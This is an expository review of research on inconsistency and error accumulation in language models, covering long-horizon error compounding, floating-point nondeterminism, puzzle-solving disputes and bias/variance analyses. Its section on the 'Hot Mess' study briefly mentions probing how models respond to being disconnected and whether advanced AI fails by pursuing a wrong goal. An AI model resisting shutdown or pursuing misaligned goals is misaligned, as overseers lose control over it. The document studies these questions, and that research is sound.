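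Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If *p* is its accuracy on each step, its chance of completing *t* steps without a slip is *p*ᵗ. The length at which this chance falls to *s* is:

H = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* = 0.5, a model that is 99% accurate on each step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. A gain that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore make a model far more reliable on long tasks. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

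### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that requires no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had to give the new total without writing any reasoning.

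All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued, even though the scoring did not penalise a model for starting from a wrong total.

This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes already in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was fully correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a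 text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Self-conditioning does not change the 61% in the bank example, because the first mistake there already makes the answer wrong. It matters more when a model answers several related questions in one conversation, where an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Length alone would lower the 61%, and its effect was larger in smaller models.

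Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the conversation, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh. Removing old turns helped the models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

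### What one forward pass can compute

A model that answers without writing out any steps must do all its work in a single forward pass. A 60-layer transformer performs 60 stages of processing in that pass, however long the problem is.

Sinha and colleagues cite theoretical work on this limit by Merrill and Sabharwal, who studied transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only slowly with input length. They proved that one forward pass of such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve at any input length. Working out the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. The bound doesn't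 specify the length at which a particular model will fail, and a deeper network can handle a longer list.

Written steps relax the limit because each new token brings another forward pass, which can use what the model has already written. To follow the cups, a model can write down their order after each rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a slightly modified transformer can solve the cup problem at any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the list. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, such transformers can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Neither result depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Both show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

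The adding task shows the gap between what a model could compute and what it has learned. Sinha and colleagues gave models several words at once and measured how many each could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, no model managed more than six, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The theoretical limit can't explain this failure, because a network can add numbers in parallel. It can add pairs first and then pairs of subtotals, so eight numbers need only three stages.

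With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error every 10,000 steps and Gemini about one every 540.

### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must first identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes experiments in which Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University tracked information through a model's layers as the model processed such questions.

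The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but they failed on the second hop when this result did not reach the later stages of processing soon enough. Layers run in a fixed order, so if a name emerges late, the layers that could recall facts about that person may have already run. Extra layers improved the odds of success, but larger models tended to use the first half of their layers for the first fact, however many they had. Geva notes that nothing in training encourages them to use fewer.

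A model can contradict itself on a question that combines several facts, even if it can recall each fact separately. For example, it might correctly name Stevie Wonder as a song's singer and Lula Mae Hardaway as his mother, but give a different name when asked in a single question for the mother of the song's singer. That answer is inconsistent with the first two. Writing "Stevie Wonder" before answering the combined question helps because the next forward pass then has the name in its input.

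Current models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that must require many more than two dependent steps, although solving them is different from recalling two facts. According to one report, Astra is a looped transformer. If so, its design may also help with two-hop questions, because a name that emerged late in one pass through the layers would be available at the start of the next.

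### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

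Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles of different sizes. On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

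In one of their results, Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. This is a direct example of inconsistency, because the shortest solutions to both puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves, so the model got moves right in one puzzle that it got wrong in the other. Random slips may explain part of the difference, since the first slip can come at any point.

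A constant error rate per move would also make the success rate collapse suddenly as disks are added. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to about 99.33% accuracy per move. The table shows the success rates that the same accuracy per move would give for other numbers of disks.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of no slip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81 |
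| 6 | 63 | 66 |
| 7 | 127 | 43 |
| 8 | 255 | 18 |
| 9 | 511 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 |

R1's accuracy collapsed at nine disks. At the calculated success rate of about 3.3%, 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling was not the main cause, because R1 failed even earlier, at eight disks, with the temperature set to zero. But a model can make mistakes without random sampling if it gives a wrong move the highest probability. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one attempt.

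In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiments. One of his objections is that long solutions approach the limit on a model's output. But at about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that. He suggests that they cut their own answers short, and quotes output from one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten, according to a revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper.

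Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models could therefore produce a method that works for any number of disks. But such programs are common in textbooks and online, so a model could reproduce one from memory, and writing a program doesn't require keeping track of the disks.

His strongest objection is that the original study counted every attempt at an unsolvable version of the river-crossing puzzle as a failure. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The revised version leaves out these cases and notes that the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

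*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the river-crossing puzzle, the model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, and it solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The puzzle's difficulty depended more on how few valid solutions there were than on the number of moves.

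Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs did not fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether carrying out a known method counts as reasoning. Sinha and colleagues say that the models understood the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this view with a 10-disk puzzle whose disks had random labels, to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell as more moves were requested, closely matching a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. This is evidence against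 a sudden breakdown in reasoning, but it doesn't identify what causes each error. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write out the position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system perfectly solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves. The system splits the task into single moves and has several model calls vote on each one. If each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the system accepts a move once it leads by four votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about 1 in 100 million. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 1%. Voting only on the final answers to long tasks is much less effective. Sinha and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains in the adding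 task.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested single models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found that performance collapsed on longer ones. The puzzle sizes at which these models failed may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are newer.

### Longer arguments without lower accuracy

Longer arguments did not consistently cause more errors in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025), which is some evidence against complexity as an explanation for inconsistency. The study gave 28 models 20 kinds of argument based on rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models with more than 90% accuracy overall, arguments with more than three premises did not systematically lower accuracy. Weaker models were less stable, but their accuracy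 did not consistently decline with length either.

In one of these arguments, the premises are that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, that A is not on the table and that B is red. The model has to judge whether B is probably on the table. The extra premises make the argument longer but add no steps that depend on earlier ones, so the result is stronger evidence against using length to measure complexity than against the idea that errors accumulate over many steps. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

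Conflicts between premises seem to have affected accuracy more than length did. In one four-premise argument, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not. Nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Kirkpatrick and Sterken list this among the longer arguments that gave the best models no trouble, but elsewhere they report that one version of GPT-4 Turbo scored below chance on it, despite 91% accuracy overall.

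Step-by-step prompting often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among models that scored above 75% without it. Some responses treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", while others contained sound steps but reached a conclusion that conflicted with them. When a question needs only one inference, extra steps are unnecessary and can introduce errors.

### Multi-part queries on a knowledge graph

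Arakelyan's thesis offers two remedies for inconsistencies caused by complexity. The first concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a link from a composer to a country. Because most graphs are incomplete, researchers train link predictors to score how plausible a missing link is. These predictors learn from single links, but many questions depend on several links.

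*Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Which people are German and produced the music for the film *Constantine*?" Their program scores each candidate on both parts. An answer must satisfy both, so one way to combine the scores is to take the lower one. The "adjusted" columns in the table show the effect of subtracting an illustrative 8 from the music scores.

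| Candidate | German | Music | Lower score | Music, adjusted | Lower score, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Shepard | 1.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Klaus Badelt | 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Without the adjustment, the program picks Shepard, an American actor, over Badelt, a German composer who worked on the film. The program uses only the lower of each candidate's two scores, and the music scores are so much higher than the nationality scores that it in effect ignores them. After the adjustment, both scores count and the program picks Badelt, even though the predictor still wrongly rates Shepard as more likely to be German.

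The actual method learns the adjustment from example queries:

adjusted score = score × (1 + α) + β

The values of α and β can differ between types of link. The link predictor stays unchanged, and the adjustment adds only 0.03% to the number of parameters. Arakelyan and colleagues trained the adjustment on queries like the one about *Constantine*, in which every part describes the answer directly. They also tested it on chains, such as finding musicians who received an award associated with a certain genre. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, for chains of different lengths on three graphs.

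| Graph | Scores | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | Original | 89.2 | 54.3 | 28.6 |
| FB15K | Adjusted | 89.2 | 64.5 | 57.9 |
| FB15K-237 | Original | 46.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| FB15K-237 | Adjusted | 46.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| NELL995 | Original | 60.4 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| NELL995 | Adjusted | 60.4 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

Results fell with every added step, as the complexity account predicts. But on FB15K, the adjustment doubled the three-step score without changing what the predictor had learned about single links, so much of the apparent effect of complexity there came from scores that combined poorly. On the other two graphs, most of the decline remained after the adjustment.

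The method averaged 35.1 across all graphs and query types, only slightly above the 34.4 of the best previous method. These scores measure accuracy, and Arakelyan and colleagues did not test whether the model's answer to a whole query agreed with its answers to the query's parts.

### FLARE

The thesis's other remedy, FLARE, is for language models. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, prompt a model to work in stages:

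1. Write a plan for answering the question.
2. Turn the plan into code in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and logical rules.
3. Write out a simulated search through those facts and rules, including dead ends, as if running the code.
4. Give the final answer.

The model simulates the search because many everyday questions, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", are hard to express in strict code. Suppose the code lists gel and latex as parts of the plant and describes latex as bitter. If the search then relies on a statement that latex is sweet, which is not in the code, Arakelyan and colleagues call this a hallucination. If the search skips latex and so leaves part of the code unused, they call this sub-optimal reasoning. New facts that follow from a step, such as 5 + 6 = 11, do not count as hallucinations.

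They also ran the code in a real Prolog system and compared its search line by line with the simulated one. About 67% of the programs ran. Models whose simulated searches were closer to the real ones answered more accurately. On average, searches that led to correct answers left 4.1% of the code's relations unused, compared with 7.7% for those that led to wrong answers. This doesn't prove that a more faithful search improves accuracy, because an easy question could lead to both a faithful search and a correct answer.

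FLARE did not always beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the accuracy of Cohere's Command R+ from 48.4% to 70.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and that of GPT-4o from 75.3% to 88.0% on a set of logical deduction problems. But it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 85.2% to 72.7% on the GSM8K word problems.

Three models averaged 33.8% on GSM8K when they answered straight after writing the plan, without the code and search, compared with 64.0% for the full FLARE method. On StrategyQA both averages were 67.8%, so the plan alone was enough to produce FLARE's results there.

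Checking the search against the code can reveal that a model did not follow the facts and rules it wrote, but it cannot reveal that those facts and rules are wrong. Even when the real Prolog system ran the code, the answer was correct only 47% of the time on average.

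## Variation between runs on the same question

A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation may get it right on the next run, even though the question and the model's parameters are the same. One cause is that most systems deliberately choose tokens at random. Another is that computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on what else the computer is processing at the time.

### Sampling from the probabilities

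The network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The program then turns the logits into probabilities, where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1 and no other token matters. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5, it answers "Yes" 88% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

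If a model answers Yes with probability *p* and otherwise No, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. This probability is 2% for Gemini's answers about the Ajay River and, if every answer other than No was Yes, 47% for its answers about the salt flat.

Setting the temperature to zero, which is called greedy decoding, removes the randomness of sampling. The text still often differs between runs, although many developers expect it to be the same.

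### How rounding changes a sum

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Because computers round after each addition, the order of additions can change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125, so any total between those two rounds to one or the other.

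- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

FP32 gives the same total in both orders here, but it fails to do so for other numbers.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number in a hidden state. Graphics processors (GPUs) speed this up by splitting a long sum into blocks, adding up the blocks in parallel and combining the results. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the split depends on the size of the batch, as *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains. One user's request can therefore change the order of the additions behind another user's answer, although the contents of the two requests never mix. Different types of GPU also split the same sum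 differently.

### From one token to a different answer

These errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different system configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. Even the first gap, of almost six percentage points, corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the logits, which is a single rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32.

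One changed word can lead to a different argument. Suppose the question is how many posts a straight 20-metre fence needs, with a post every 4 metres. One run might continue "I know the length and the spacing, so 20 ÷ 4 = 5". The other might continue "I have to count the posts at both ends" and reach the correct answer, 6.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often such flips occur. At 32,640 points in a text, they compared a small model's top choice when it processed the text alone with its top choice when it processed the text in a batch of 32. In BF16, 320 choices changed, or about 1%. At that rate, a 100-token response would have a 63% chance of containing at least one flip if flips were independent. In FP32, no choices changed. Processing the text alone a second time also changed nothing, so the rounding errors are repeatable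 under the same conditions.

They also found that the errors disappeared at some text lengths. One model's logits changed at about 54% of points in texts of 256 tokens but at none in texts of 512 tokens, so a developer who tested only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

Gond and colleagues compared full responses that Llama-3.1-8B produced alone with those it produced in changing batches. The responses often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged again almost immediately.

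### Greedy decoding on 12 configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation across configurations in percentage points. For length, they calculated the standard deviation in tokens for each problem, then averaged over the problems.

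| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps slightly more digits than BF16. The paper's abstract understates the largest effects, describing them as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 results means that the best and worst differ by at least 17 points.

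The two DeepSeek models reason at length, which creates more chances for a token to change between runs. They also had a limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two, so the length of their outputs could vary more. On a larger set of 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation in accuracy was only 1.04 points in BF16. Gains and losses on individual problems tend to cancel out in a large set, so accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change.

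### Making runs repeatable

Computing everything in FP32 makes flips rare but needs roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which uses less memory by storing the model's weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 for each calculation. The order of addition can still vary, but the resulting errors are usually too small to change a token.

Batch-invariant computation, developed by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, performs the additions in each sum in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This prevents the GPU from choosing the fastest method for each batch. Gond and colleagues found that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, was 63% slower at peak speed. He and colleagues had reported a slowdown of about 20%, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the hardware and the size of the calculation. In another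 test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of the 11 users asked for repeatable output, because all the requests then had to use the slower method.

Gond and colleagues' alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. It recomputes a recent stretch of tokens in a fixed order and, if a token differs, goes back to the last one that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the check adds no overhead for users who don't need repeatable output.

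LLM-42 works only within one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that fixes the order of addition across three types of GPU. ReproFuse gave bit-for-bit identical results in all seven test calculations, while LayerCast's results never matched on all three GPUs. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it covers only a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic.

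Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause of apparent variation. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model a different input. This alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the arithmetic, fine-tuning it to widen the gap between its two highest logits. This reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy on word problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

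### Splitting error into bias and variance

Repeatable arithmetic makes a model's errors repeatable too. To find out how much of a model's error varies between runs, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled each question many times. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide error into two parts:

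error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

One version of the calculation uses the Brier score, which treats answers as lists of numbers. With options A to D and A correct, the target *y* is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that answers B gives *f* = (0, 1, 0, 0). If *f̄* is the average over runs, then:

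mean of ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + mean of ‖*f̄* − *f*‖²

The symbol ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared entries. A run that answers B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, and a run that answers A has an error of 0.

| Answers over many runs | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
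| 90% A, 10% B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence. Whenever a model's answers to a question include only one wrong option, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high value therefore means that a model doesn't make the same errors on every run, not that it is unreliable.

### The tasks and the samples

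Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on four kinds of task:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, where the answer is the list of automated tests that the model's code passes.
- Safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.
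- An artificial task in which small transformers imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Each question was sampled at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the samples came from three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance may come from the changing examples rather than from run-to-run variation on an identical prompt. The artificial task is even further from measuring run-to-run variation, because its models ran at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points and the variance therefore reflects differences between inputs.

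For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a different formula for their main results, based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar patterns with the Brier score.

### Reasoning length, model size and ensembling

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, on programming tasks, with the number of actions. Questions that need longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the responses to each question at their median length. Error-incoherence was higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

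Model size had no such consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, but the rise was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest MMLU questions in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3. In the artificial task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance.

Ensembling means averaging several answers to the same question. Averaging *E* independent answers lowers error-incoherence because it divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model that splits evenly between A and B, averaging ten answers reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They point out that ensembling is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because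 the model can't undo its actions and try again.

### Does length cause the variation?

The comparison within each question doesn't settle whether longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. Longer responses would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Inconsistency could also lead to longer reasoning, since a model may write more before choosing when it is split between two answers.

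A better test is to change the length deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the idea that length alone causes the variation. Responses may instead be longer when a question is difficult for the model. Hägele and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a long response, which could still be true if a larger budget also helps models correct them.

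*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with the logarithmic formula. If each run names a single option, the formula's "average" is almost entirely the most common answer. When that answer is correct, the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. A model therefore scores about 1 on a question whether it is right 60% or 99% of the time. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60% scores about 0.67. The problem is less serious for the main results from Claude, o3-mini and o4-mini, because those models gave a probability for each option.

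In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects mainly to the claims about size and safety. RobertM notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions, and argues that a very capable model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent even if it could pursue its goals effectively. One of the paper's researchers replied, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model capability inconsistent and the effect of length their most robust finding.

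### Errors that repeat

Other research has found that many errors recur from run to run. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in templates for maths questions and found that failures clustered on a small subset of values. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took 20 samples per question and examined the questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Wrong samples often gave the same answer, and did so more in larger models and models trained to reason. Looking only at these questions favours agreement, because a wrong answer can win the vote only if it is common, but this doesn't obviously explain why the models differed.

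Shen and Yao use a simple formula to show when more samples help. If *p* is the share of correct answers and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong option, the correct answer's expected lead is:

Δ = *p* − κ(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs. If half of its wrong answers are the same, κ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, so voting over many samples will usually select the correct answer. If 90% are the same, κ is 0.9 and Δ is −0.14, so taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

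### Agents that take different steps

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, so two runs can differ in their actions as well as their answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that each required facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

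The table compares questions where a model used one or two distinct action sequences with questions where it used four or more. The last two columns give the difference in accuracy between these groups on hard questions, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was more accurate when its actions were more consistent.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average number of sequences | Accuracy, 1–2 sequences (%) | Accuracy, 4 or more (%) | Hard questions, original scoring | Hard questions, rescored |
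|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 2.3 | 86.4 | 60.3 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 2.4 | 85.9 | 53.1 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 4.2 | 82.3 | 64.7 | −5.6 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 3.2 | 86.5 | 41.2 | −4.2 | +11.5 |

Overall, consistent actions went with correct answers. On the 36 hardest questions, the link reversed for three of the four models, but Mehta attributes this to the scoring. The original method rejected some correct answers over small differences in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". A model that gave such an answer on every run looked consistently wrong. These mistakes could also have made easy questions look hard, because Mehta used the models' own scores to measure difficulty. With a more lenient method that counts shared words, the link was positive for all four models.

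Consistent errors were still common. On the hard questions, the original grading method marked the models wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where their actions were consistent, and about 70% of those 52 answers were actually wrong. This helps explain why a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. For every model except Gemini, answering only when all three runs agreed worked better, with 87% to 88% accuracy on the 54% to 62% of questions where they did agree.

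Longer sequences of actions also varied more, which is partly unavoidable because each extra step is another chance to differ. In a small test at temperature zero, Llama still used an average of 2.3 different sequences in five runs, and GPT-5 used 1.4. Rounding errors may explain this remaining variation, although Mehta did not test this.

### Contradictions without variation

A model can give the same answer to a question on every run and still contradict itself across questions, for example by always answering Yes to both a comparison and its reverse.

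Removing variation can even make contradictions more frequent. Suppose a model answers Yes to the original question with probability *a* and to the reversed question with probability *b*, and otherwise answers No. Its two answers contradict each other with probability:

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, perhaps because the model tends to answer Yes to questions of this type, this comes to 52%. If the model always gave its more probable answer, it would say Yes to both questions and the figure would rise to 100%. If *b* were 0.4 instead, the figure would be 48%, and always giving the more probable answer would reduce it to zero.

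Liu, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next-80B changed its answers far more often when they rewrote a logic problem than when they reran it unchanged. Most of its inconsistency would therefore have remained even if every run had been repeatable.

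## Training on one example at a time

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question can still contradict itself across different questions. Pres and colleagues attribute many of these contradictions to standard training methods, which score each answer on its own. Developers could penalise contradictions between answers during training.

### Scoring answers separately or together

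Supervised fine-tuning has this objective for chosen answers *y* to inputs *x*:

maximise Σ log p_θ(*y* | *x*)

Reinforcement learning has this one for the model's own answers *ŷ*:

maximise Σ E[reward(*x*, *ŷ*)]

E[…] means the average over the model's possible answers. Both objectives are pointwise, which means that each term in the sum depends on one input and no term compares the answers to two different inputs. The relational objective of Pres and colleagues makes that comparison, using the consistency function φ, which is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one:

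maximise E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Suppose X is bigger than Y, so the right answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" is Yes and the right answer to "Is Y bigger than X?" is No. One model answers each question correctly with probability 0.6. Another answers the first correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4. The two models score the same on the fine-tuning objective, because 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.4 are both 0.36. But the first model's two answers contradict each other in 48% of sampled pairs, and the second model's in 58%.

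Pres and colleagues accept that pointwise training could still produce consistency if the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases. They doubt that it will, because developers are running out of new text to train on.

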